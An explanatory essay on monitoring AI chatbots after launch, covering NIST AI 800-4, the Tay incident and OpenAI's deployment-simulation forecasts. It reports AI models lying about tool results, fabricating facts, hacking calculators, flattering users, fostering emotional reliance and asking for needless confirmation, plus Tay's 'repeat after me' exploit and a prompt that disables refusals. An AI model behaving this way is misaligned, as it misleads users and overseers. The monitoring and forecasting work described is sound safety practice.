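# Monitoring AI Systems in the First Period After Launch

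## What monitoring after launch means

Monitoring after launch means observing how an AI system behaves once real people are using it, to find what earlier tests missed. Developers test a system before they release it, but they choose the questions and control the conditions, and users ask other questions. A chatbot's replies also vary even when the input is the same, so it may answer a question well one day and badly the next.

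In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and guidance, published working definitions of the post-deployment period and of monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper dates the post-deployment period from the moment a system enters "at least partial working operation", so a chatbot that a company has opened to one customer in a hundred is already deployed. It defines monitoring as "any type of measurement" in that period, such as tracking, evaluation or data collection, whether or not it runs continuously.

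That is very broad, but they narrow it by counting only measurements of the AI system and the components it directly interacts with. This excludes how many office workers use chatbots and how chatbots affect wages. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argued in *Position* for a broader scope, in which governments would combine information on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. The narrower sense is the useful one for a developer in the first week after a launch.

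NIST AI 800-4 draws on published papers and workshops. Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, for which they also asked three language models for suggestions. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 people, including academics, independent evaluators and people from companies that run AI products. The reading list grew to 87 papers, none published after June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

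So the document is decent evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it offers almost no evidence on which monitoring methods work. It describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". One workshop participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". How often to monitor is also unsettled.

### Six things to monitor

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The chatbot examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from NIST.

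| Category | Guiding question | Example with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | After an update, it gets more arithmetic questions wrong |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Replies slow to a crawl every Monday morning |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | It agrees with whatever a user already believes |
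| Security | Where is the system open to attack and misuse? | Users pass around a prompt that switches off its refusals |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | It keeps personal details for longer than the law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Students across a country stop drafting their own essays |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues admit. A chatbot that flatters users has a human-factors problem, but if its developer trained it not to flatter, it also has a functionality problem. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean that researchers have neglected the human side.

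### One bad answer, five activities

Monitoring sits close to four other activities, and people often run them together. An invented case helps to pull them apart. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it is fine to mix bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner. (It isn't. The mixture gives off toxic gas.)

Before the release, testers asked the chatbot 500 questions about household chemicals, and it answered all of them correctly. This is **pre-release testing**, and it can miss rare errors. If the chatbot gets such questions wrong once in 10,000 times, 500 independent questions have only about a 5% chance of turning up even one wrong answer (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Once users ask 100,000 such questions a day, the same error rate produces about ten wrong answers every day.

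A filter checks the bleach reply before it reaches the user. The filter lets the reply through because it contains no threats, sexual material or instructions for a weapon. This is **content moderation**, which means deciding whether to show, block or label a single message. The user gets dangerous advice even though the filter works as designed.

**Monitoring** means examining many messages together. The developer samples the week's conversations, has a second AI model mark each answer about household chemicals as safe or unsafe, and finds 5 unsafe answers per 10,000, up from 1 with the previous version. No single complaint would have revealed this increase. The developer now knows that something has changed, though probably not why.

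**Incident response** begins when somebody decides to act on the finding. The developer might restore the previous version, add a filter for questions about mixing cleaners, and try to reach the people who received the advice. Stopping a failure, repairing the system and helping those affected is called remediation. At the NIST workshops, one participant asked who is responsible for remediation, and another said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly.

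An **audit** usually comes later. The auditor, ideally someone from outside the company, checks whether the developer sampled the conversations as it had promised, how long it took to notice the bleach answers, and what it did next. Monitoring measures the system and an audit checks the developer, but this distinction is only a workable convention. Rao and colleagues list the relationship between the two among their open questions.

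In practice the activities feed one another. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain a small example from June 2025. OpenAI had deployed a new version of o4-mini to improve the length of replies, and withdrew it less than a week later because automated monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. A flag on one message looks like the product of moderation. Counting the flags and noticing the rise is monitoring, and going back to the earlier version is response. The announcement gave no figures, so it is hard to judge how large the rise was or how quickly OpenAI caught it.

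### Prevalence, graders and baselines

The bleach case has already relied on three ideas that come up whenever anyone monitors a chatbot.

*Prevalence* is the share of turns or conversations in which a given behaviour occurs, where a turn is one user message and the system's reply. If 20 of 1,000 ten-turn conversations each contain exactly one rude reply, prevalence is 0.2% by turns and 2% by conversations. Both figures are correct, but a developer who compares last month's figure by turns with this month's figure by conversations will see a tenfold increase even if the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

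A *grader* is an AI model or classifier that labels outputs for a given behaviour, like the second model that marked answers as safe or unsafe. Rao and colleagues use the common term "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers use graders because people cannot read millions of conversations. Graders make mistakes, and it is hard to know how many because somebody must first establish the correct labels. For systems in live use, those labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to a paper by Dolin and colleagues that NIST quotes.

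A *baseline* is the rate against which a developer compares the live figures. Five unsafe answers per 10,000 is worse than before if the last version gave one, and better if it gave twenty. The baseline can come from the previous version, pre-release tests or a forecast, but each has weaknesses. For example, a new product has no previous version. Rao and colleagues list setting baselines as a gap in current practice, along with setting thresholds for how far a figure may deviate before somebody acts.

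### How a system changes while people use it

When prevalence rises, either the users or the system may have changed. How seriously to consider a change in the system depends on which parts of it can change after launch. There are four broad arrangements, and real products combine them.

**Systems that learn live from users.** Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies. A system that learns live keeps adjusting them while people use it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Users who argue with a refusal often turn out to have a good reason for their request. An assistant that learns from what satisfies people would therefore refuse less and less, even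 with no attacker involved, and after six months the original safety tests would no longer describe the model in use. Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter chatbot from 2016, is the usual cautionary example.

**Some developers retrain their systems periodically.** The developer collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it, and the weights don't change between releases. The gap is typically weeks or months, but it can be much shorter. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours for Composer, a coding model from the programming tools company Cursor. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward scores, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result if it shows no significant regression.

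This is formally periodic retraining, since the model is tested between learning and release, but for monitoring purposes it is nearly live learning. At one stage the reward scheme had no penalty for code that Composer had not written, and training pushed the model towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of replies with edits began to fall. Jackson and colleagues caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. The versions concerned had presumably passed the tests before release. If so, live monitoring revealed a problem that the tests had missed.

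**Systems with fixed weights but changing memory, prompts or tools.** In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what it called an update to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages. On 10 January it reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time on two settings and unintentionally did the same on a third, which it restored on 4 February. Both changes could shift the figures that a monitoring team watches, even though neither came with a new model.

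**Systems that stay fixed throughout** are rarer than one might expect. A business can come close by building on a model through a developer's programming interface, with one set of instructions and no memory. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that each model name there refers to one unchanging set of weights and that an updated version gets a new name. It also warns that the machinery around the model, including its safety classifiers and the logic that selects its words, can change and cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page describes a name that always points to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT, so a business's product built on it can start behaving differently without its makers changing anything. The surest way to keep a system fixed is to download a model's weights and run them on one's own machines with unchanging software and instructions, though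 the users will still change.

ChatGPT and Claude have fixed weights but changing surroundings, and their developers replace the models from time to time. Neither is a live learner in the strict sense. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that the most advanced models did not yet learn this way at scale. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* makes the same point, noting that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights.

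Memory does change constantly. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary of each user's context that the system continually updates from past chats and other sources, such as files and connected apps. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* explains that Claude stores topics during a conversation so that it can use them in the next one. The feature is on by default for individual users. OpenAI may also use chats on personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models, unless the user switches that off. A conversation can therefore soon change how ChatGPT responds to that user, through memory, and perhaps months later change how it responds to everyone, through a new model.

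Whether this makes them learning systems depends on the definition. If a learning system is software that changes its behaviour in response to interactions while in use, a chatbot with memory qualifies, but it learns separately for each user. Suppose a user falsely insists that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix. The damage would probably be limited to that user's later conversations, and deleting the stored item and the chat it came from should undo it. In a system that updates its weights while in use, the same false correction, repeated by enough people, could reach everyone. The Oxford group points out that nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

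These chatbots' features also change faster than their models do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 list audio uploads on the 6th, GPT-6 in ordinary chats on the 7th, new voices on the 15th and access to users' iCloud mail and calendars on the 27th. Each of these gives people something new to try, and a team that begins a new monitoring period only when a new model comes out will miss most of them.

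## Why the first hours and weeks call for closer watching

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down about 16 hours later, after it posted racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages. Three computer ethicists later used the case to argue that people must watch a new system closely on its first day, at least if the system learns from its users. Today's main chatbots don't learn from users in real time, so it matters how much of the argument holds without that learning.

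### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft's chatbot Tay imitated a flippant 19-year-old American. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes it as an experiment in "conversational understanding" that talked to people through tweets and direct messages. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, published *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) two days after the launch. He wrote that an earlier Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, had some 40 million users in China, and that the company wanted to know whether a similar one would captivate people in a very different culture. Microsoft aimed Tay at 18- to 24-year-olds in the US.

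Hernandez (2016) reported in *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants* that the developers worked from anonymised public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Fortune (2016) wrote on launch day that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. That same day, one of the developers told BuzzFeed, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets" (quoted in Walker, 2016).

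Lee wrote that before the launch the team had planned a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. The stress tests were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", which sounds more like checking that friendly users would enjoy themselves than finding out what hostile ones could do. Lee also wrote that the team had prepared for many types of abuse. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) gives some support for this, reporting that Tay had prepared replies on certain sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after New York police put him in a chokehold. But Ingram's *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016) reported that Microsoft had apparently not filtered racist labels or common expletives.

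Within hours, users discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and they used this to make it say the most offensive things they could think of. Many of the worst tweets came from this trick, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, but some did not. When somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied, "It was made up". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that Tay made a crude remark about Taylor Swift after little more than some teasing about pop music.

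Microsoft started deleting tweets during the day. Some observers suspected that its staff were editing the replies, because Tay gave several people almost identical statements against Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that targeted women in the video game industry. Just after midnight, the account signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now".

Microsoft at first blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Lee later described a "coordinated attack" on "a vulnerability", which he did not specify, but he also admitted a "critical oversight" and accepted full responsibility for it.

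A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and it failed again, this time without any attackers. It got stuck in a loop, sending "You are too fast, please take a rest" to itself and several other accounts several times a second. Fortune (2016) reported that the messages filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft took Tay down again.

Tay's learning may have had little to do with the first failure. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, argued on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), that the root cause was poor quality assurance. In a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, he concluded that Tay used ALICE, an open-source library of hand-written chatbot rules, or something similar, and that "repeat after me" was an old rule that nobody had removed. If he was right, the main exploit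 was an ordinary bug, and a tester trying to provoke embarrassing replies might have found it in an afternoon. According to Wikipedia, however, it is not publicly known whether the repeating was a built-in feature or something Tay had learned. Repetition also cannot explain the Holocaust reply, which could have come from the original training data as easily as from anything users taught Tay that day.

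### The argument for a human watch

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, treat Tay as a case of learning software, which they begin by contrasting with ordinary software. When a company releases an ordinary program, the code stops changing, and some group of people understands it well enough to trace an error to its source. This is why public beta testing works. Users report faults, and developers find the cause and release a patch.

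Learning software keeps changing after release, and many such systems use neural networks that even their builders find hard to interpret. Developers therefore cannot be confident how a system will behave later, and when it misbehaves they may be unable to explain why or fix it quickly. Miller and colleagues do not think this ignorance is an excuse. They think Microsoft may well have failed to foresee the particular attack, but that it should have expected *some* unforeseen behaviour and reduced the risk before release.

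They conclude from this that human monitoring, especially in the first 24 hours, is "a minimum level of appropriate professional behavior". They point out that Lee expected to learn more from this period of wider contact with users. A company that releases a system to find out what it does has little excuse for not monitoring it.

Miller and colleagues also criticize developers who wait for complaints. They could not tell whether Microsoft reacted to Tay's tweets or to the public outcry about them, and they wondered whether the company had left Tay running as long as it could, to learn more, until outside pressure forced it to stop. This is speculation, and the deletions suggest that somebody at Microsoft was paying attention before the shutdown. But their general point, that a web page for reporting problems "is not sufficient", seems right. One reason, which they do not give, may be that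 people who persuade a chatbot to say something vile have got what they wanted, so they are unlikely to report it. Complaints come from third parties who happen to see the result, and a private chat has no third parties.

Monitoring is only a small part of what they ask for. They set out four imperatives:

- Developers should control the environment in which the system first learns, ideally with volunteers who have opted in.
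- Governments should regulate systems that learn from the public, with something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people.
- Developers should be exceptionally open about what they do not know about the system.
- Developers should do more testing and filtering than for other software, and allow longer lead times before the system affects outsiders.

Someone who accepted all four would release a system like Tay later and to fewer people, and by then the first 24 hours would matter less.

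Lee had already made the opposing case in his apology, writing that Microsoft could not fully predict how people would misuse such a system "without learning from mistakes", and that developers have to improve AI through repeated contact with large numbers of people, often in public. He added that they should enter each new setting with great caution and improve step by step.

Lee and his critics agree that nobody can predict everything, but Lee would expose the system to more people so that its developers can learn, while Miller and colleagues would limit access until the developers know more. Which approach is better depends largely on whether a controlled group would ever produce the behaviour that matters. Microsoft's own user studies apparently did not, and well-behaved volunteers might have chatted with Tay for a month without anyone typing "repeat after me" followed by a slur. Thomas's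 diagnosis suggests that paid attackers would have found this flaw. Lee has a point about public use in general, but Tay is a poor example because Microsoft could probably have learned the same lesson in private. His argument for learning from public use also does not justify leaving the system unwatched while the public uses it.

The ethicists' argument also has a gap, because it doesn't explain why the first 24 hours need closer watching than later days. If a system keeps changing, its developers know as little about its future behaviour on day 50 as on day one, so their ignorance alone is a reason to watch it for as long as it learns. The paper offers no data on whether the first day is worse. Its argument is ethical and based on Tay, with a brief comparison to Google Photos, which in 2015 labelled photos of Black people as "gorillas".

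### What it would take to keep the tweets from the public

Miller and colleagues also claim that monitoring would have led to "none of the offensive behavior being seen by the public". This is true only of pre-publication review, in which the developer holds each output until a person or program approves it. Someone watching a live feed sees an offensive tweet when the public does. Miller and colleagues apparently mean pre-publication review, since they add that the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded. The day after the launch, Azeem Azhar, an AI expert whom Ingram quotes, similarly suggested that Microsoft could have had people check Tay's replies by hand at first and accepted longer waits for users.

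How many people would that have taken? Hernandez and MIT Technology Review both reported on 24 March that the account had posted more than 96,000 tweets. New America and Wikipedia both give 16 hours as the time that Tay was active. Then:

96,000 tweets ÷ 16 hours = 6,000 an hour = 100 a minute

A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each tweet can check six a minute, so Microsoft would have needed about 17 people working without a break to review 100 tweets a minute. That is about 267 hours of work in total, which a company of Microsoft's size could easily have paid for.

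Seventeen reviewers is a minimum. Ten seconds per tweet is only a guess, and a reviewer often has to read the message that Tay was answering. The tweet count also leaves out direct messages, and traffic comes in bursts. Suppose users provoked 200 tweets a minute for ten minutes. Seventeen reviewers can clear 102 a minute, so a queue of 980 would build up. Once traffic fell back to 100 a minute, they could reduce the queue by only two tweets a minute and would need about eight hours to clear it. Twenty-five reviewers would face a queue of 500 and clear it in ten minutes.

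Watching the tweets after publication would have taken much less work. Suppose that 1% of Tay's tweets were offensive, or 960 over 16 hours (nobody has published the real share). A single reviewer who read five randomly chosen tweets a minute would find an offensive one after 20 minutes on average. By then Tay would have posted about 20 offensive tweets, and if the reviewer could shut it down immediately, the other 940 would never appear.

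Reviewers also make mistakes. If the 17 people who checked every tweet in advance let through 2% of the offensive ones, the public would still see about 19 over the 16 hours, roughly as many as with the lone reviewer. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the lone reviewer ends the experiment after 20 minutes and the 17 keep it going all day. But it suggests that a developer who can tolerate a few bad outputs, and is prepared to switch the system off, gets most of the protection with far fewer reviewers. Where a single bad output could do serious damage, every output needs to be reviewed in advance.

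None of this scales to a popular chatbot. At a million replies an hour, spending ten seconds on each would take nearly 2,800 reviewers working at once. The replies are also much longer than tweets, and every user would have to wait. Many developers have a program check replies in advance, but a filter catches what somebody designed it to catch. People still have to look for the failures that nobody thought of, nearly always after the user has read the reply.

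### Models that do not learn from their users

The ethicists Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf returned to the subject once large language models had become common. *When AI Moves Downstream* calls AI inherently risky because it "changes as it acquires new information", and insists that developers have a duty to anticipate problems before release. A model with fixed weights, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, does not change in this way, but there are four other plausible reasons to pay special attention to its first weeks.

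People will ask a newly launched AI system things that nobody tested. This problem is worst at the beginning, because as the weeks pass, a new conversation is more and more likely to resemble one the developer has already seen. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users, even though the model did not learn from live use and no attacker caused the failure. Unfamiliar requests also return whenever the product or the world changes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) lists new applications, world events, new connections to outside tools and the seasons among the things that change what people ask.

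A launch also attracts people who want to break the system. Tay had over 50,000 followers within a day, and some of them tried to make it misbehave from the start. It makes little difference to such people whether the system learns from its users, since "repeat after me" would have worked equally well on a bot that forgot every conversation. A trick that works on a model with fixed weights keeps working for everyone who copies it until the developer changes something, so detection is especially valuable in the hours before the trick spreads. It is harder to say how soon attackers lose interest, and Tay provides no evidence on this because Microsoft switched it off while they were still attacking it.

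A failure also harms more people when the system has a large audience. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies and sends a million replies a day. If its developer notices after three hours, about 12 people have received a harmful answer. After three days, about 300 have. In a trial with 10,000 replies a day, only about three people would have received one in three days. A large audience is a strong reason to detect failures quickly, but most successful products have a larger audience in their second year than in their first week. Audience size therefore supports close watching at launch mainly when a developer opens a system to everybody at once, before anyone has seen it in real use.

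The remaining reason is that the developer has very little data at the start. Suppose reviewers have read *n* randomly chosen replies and found no case of a certain failure. If the failure's true rate is *p*, the probability of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with finding no failures. After 1,000 replies without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000. After 100,000, it could be at most about 3 in 100,000. The first thousand replies that reviewers read therefore remove far more uncertainty than the hundredth thousand, which is a reason to do much of the reading early.

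But the uncertainty shrinks with the number of checked replies, not with time since launch. A large chatbot may produce 100,000 replies within minutes of its launch. If the developer's reviewers and graders need two months to check a sample of that size, the system is still statistically new after seven weeks. The calculation also assumes that neither the users nor the system changes in the meantime. Miller and colleagues' worry about ignorance applies here in a milder form, since the developer of a fixed model also begins in ignorance but can overcome it.

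### Do failures come early?

These are reasons to *expect* trouble soon after a launch. Evidence on whether it really comes then is scarce, and it points both ways.

The most relevant figures for chatbots come from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who mainly wanted to forecast a model's behaviour before its release. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as hateful content and lying about the use of tools, and calculated the weekly rate of each. To compare two rates, they divided the larger by the smaller, so a doubling and a halving both count as a factor of 2. This let them measure how much a behaviour varied during one model's deployment and how much it changed between that model and the next.

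At the median, variation within a deployment was greater than variation between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, variation between deployments was greater, so the largest changes occurred when the model changed.

Over whole deployments, the rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose again to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. A team that watched less closely after GPT-5's low rate could have missed the threefold rise with GPT-5.1. The rate of unsafe assistance with self-harm barely changed over the first three models, from 5.6 to 5.5 to 5.0, and then fell to 3.7 with GPT-5.4.

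The weekly comparison suggests that a developer who watches closely only after launches will miss a good deal of ordinary movement but will be watching when the biggest jumps occur. The comparison is not fully reliable, for several reasons. Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments while each model was in use. Some of the variation within a deployment may therefore come from small updates that nobody counted as releases, which would support watching after every change, however minor.

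Chance may also contribute to the measured variation within deployments. The sample for GPT-5 contained about 200,000 conversations from a little under 14 weeks. If the weekly rates came from that sample, with conversations spread evenly and one graded reply in each, there were about 14,400 replies a week. A behaviour with a rate of 5.6 per 100,000 would appear 0.8 times a week on average. Some weeks would have none and others two or three, so the measured rate would vary even if the true rate stayed the same. The paper gives error bars for the weekly rates, but comparing medians across behaviours doesn't remove this noise. Rates for a whole deployment are less noisy because they use more data, and that difference alone could make the variation within deployments look larger.

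The figures also do not show when within a deployment a behaviour varied most. Williams and colleagues left out weeks with less than half the usual amount of data, which could include the start of a deployment if few people had the new model yet. They left GPT-5.4 out of the weekly comparison because its data covered too little of its deployment. Their other measurements of GPT-5.4 covered days 7 to 21 after release. Weekly rates cannot show anything that happens within hours, such as Tay's failure.

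Medical devices provide a longer record. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale against its recall database. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, and 79 of the recalls (43%) came within 12 months of clearance. They describe this as about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same regulatory route, 510(k), which does not require prospective tests on people.

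The 43% figure is hard to interpret. It counts recalls, and some devices had many, so a few products can change it considerably. Recently cleared devices have also had time only for early recalls. This inflates the early share and casts doubt on the comparison with 510(k) devices in general, because those figures come from an older study of devices from 2008 to 2017.

The survival figures in the same paper are more useful, because they count each device once and allow for devices with a short history. After one year 96.6% of devices had never had a recall, after three years 93.5%, and after five years 91.8%. From these one can work out how many of the devices with a clean record had their first recall in each period:

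| Time since clearance | Devices with a first recall, per year |
|---|---|
| First year | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | about 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | about 0.9% |

So the risk of a first recall was about twice as high in the first year as in the next two. This is decent evidence that problems with AI products are discovered disproportionately early, on a scale of years.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a less clear pattern in a largely similar set of devices. Of 903 devices, 43 had a recall. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days, so more than half of the recalled devices got through their first year without one. A quarter of the recalls came within 263 days, and another quarter came after 1,092 days (about three years).

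Ren and colleagues also estimated that a typical radiology device with no clinical study and no safety reports had a 0.42% chance of recall within 30 days and a 4.91% chance within 365 days. The risk rose roughly in proportion to time, so the first month was no riskier than the average month of the first year. These estimates are very uncertain (the one-year figure could plausibly be between 1.6% and 16.8%), but they don't support the idea that the first few weeks are especially risky.

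A recall date, however, records when somebody acted. The fault may have been there since the first day, and the 458 days may consist mostly of detection delay, the time between a failure's first occurrence and the developer's recognition of it. If so, the late recalls support closer early watching, which might have brought them forward. The faults may also have appeared late because hospitals gradually began to use the devices in new ways. Ren and colleagues found usage problems in 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than any other kind of problem. Recall dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

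The time scale doesn't transfer to chatbots. A popular chatbot may handle as many cases in an hour as a hospital device does in months, and chatbots, unlike scanners, attract crowds of people who compete to elicit outrageous responses. Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. They suspect that the regulatory route misses early failures, and they propose either requiring tests on patients or letting clearances lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Better tests would probably have caught some of the first-year failures before launch.

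### Harms that take months

Some harms cannot be detected early, however many people are watching, because they take time to develop. Suppose that a chatbot makes certain users dependent on it after eight weeks of daily conversation. In the first two weeks after launch there are no cases to find, so reading ten times as many conversations from that period will not uncover the harm. Reading more conversations can, however, help the developer find a rare failure sooner.

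Such a harm may also be invisible in any single reply. Williams and colleagues had their graders label only the last reply of each conversation, which works for a slur or an invented fact but less well when each reply is kind and reasonable and the harm builds up over many conversations. For example, a user might talk to the chatbot for five minutes a day in March and three hours a day in June, and have stopped phoning friends. To notice this, somebody would have to follow the same person for several months, which raises privacy problems that reading a random sample of conversations without names does not.

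Often the damage happens outside the conversation. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may leave only thank-yous in the chat record, then do badly in an exam the following year. Someone who follows poor pension advice may not find out for a decade. Even then, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot was to blame without comparing its users with similar people who did not use it, because some students do badly and some pensions disappoint anyway.

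Early observation can pick up warning signs. Williams and colleagues tracked several behaviours, including emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage harmful dependency or exclusivity. Its rate was 12.6 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and 32.1 with GPT-5.4, measured in the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release. An increase of that size is a good reason to look further, but the rate measures only what the model wrote. In the third week, it was probably too early to know whether more users had actually become dependent.

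## Forecasting behaviour before launch

OpenAI could recognise the rise in emotional reliance with GPT-5.4 only because it had GPT-5.2's rate for comparison. Before a launch, a monitoring team should write down the rates it expects, because people can find an innocent explanation for almost any number once they have seen it.

The simplest forecast is that the new model will behave like the old one, which is often accurate enough but not always. For example, OpenAI tracks how often its models lie about tools, meaning that they misstate what a tool returned or invent a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 turns and GPT-5.4 in 207. A team that expected 65 would have seen the rate triple and might have spent the first days looking for a fault in the launch. Williams and colleagues forecast 198 for GPT-5.4. A team with that forecast before the launch would have expected roughly the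 rate it then saw, and whoever approved the release would have known about the problem while there was still time to fix it.

### Replaying old conversations with the new model

The forecast came from a method called deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model. Suppose a user has spent several messages planning a wedding with GPT-5.2 and then asks what the catering will cost for 83 guests. The researchers keep everything up to that question, throw away GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write its own. They do this for a very large number of conversations, in five steps:

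1. They pick user messages at random from recent traffic. With each message they keep the conversation that led up to it, and they drop whatever came afterwards.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the live product as they can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions for the graders. The graders then label the replies, and the resulting rates are the forecast.
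5. After the release, they run the same graders on live conversations and compare.

Random sampling separates this method from most tests because it brings in requests that no tester would have thought to write. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also points out that a developer can improve coverage by using more computing power to simulate conversations, instead of having people write more tests.

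Freezing the graders matters because if somebody rewrites a grader's instructions between the forecast and the live measurement, a difference between the two rates may come from the grader rather than the model.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so the user never reacts to the new model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. They used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed automatically. They left out temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, API traffic and every conversation with an attached file.

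### How accurate the forecasts were

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, eleven covered forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine covered dishonest or evasive conduct, such as making up facts or claiming to be working in the background.

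The study covers four models, and so three transitions from one model to the next. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the live results only for GPT-5.4.

The easiest forecast to make is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine of the forbidden-content categories, so the three steps give 27 cases. The live rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 of them. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

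That is a good result, with two qualifications. First, three of the difficult prompts' six errors were in the extremism category, where every model had passed every test. The tests therefore predicted no change, which counted as an error each time. A test that every model passes has a real weakness, but all three errors come from that one weakness. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Second, in the 14 cases where the rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

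Tests on difficult prompts can give a misleading forecast of behaviour after launch, because most requests from ordinary users are less extreme. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of such failures in live use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across all 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

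These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knows roughly which ones are common will get a high correlation. Calculations from the published rates for GPT-5.4 show that a forecast of no change would have had a correlation of about 0.87 with the live rates, compared with 0.88 for deployment simulation. The median error of both forecasts is a factor of about 1.5.

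The two forecasts fail in different places, though, as some of the categories show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

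All rates are per 100,000 turns. The simulation was very accurate for the top two rows. For the others it predicted the wrong direction of change, including for emotional reliance, where a warning would have been especially useful.

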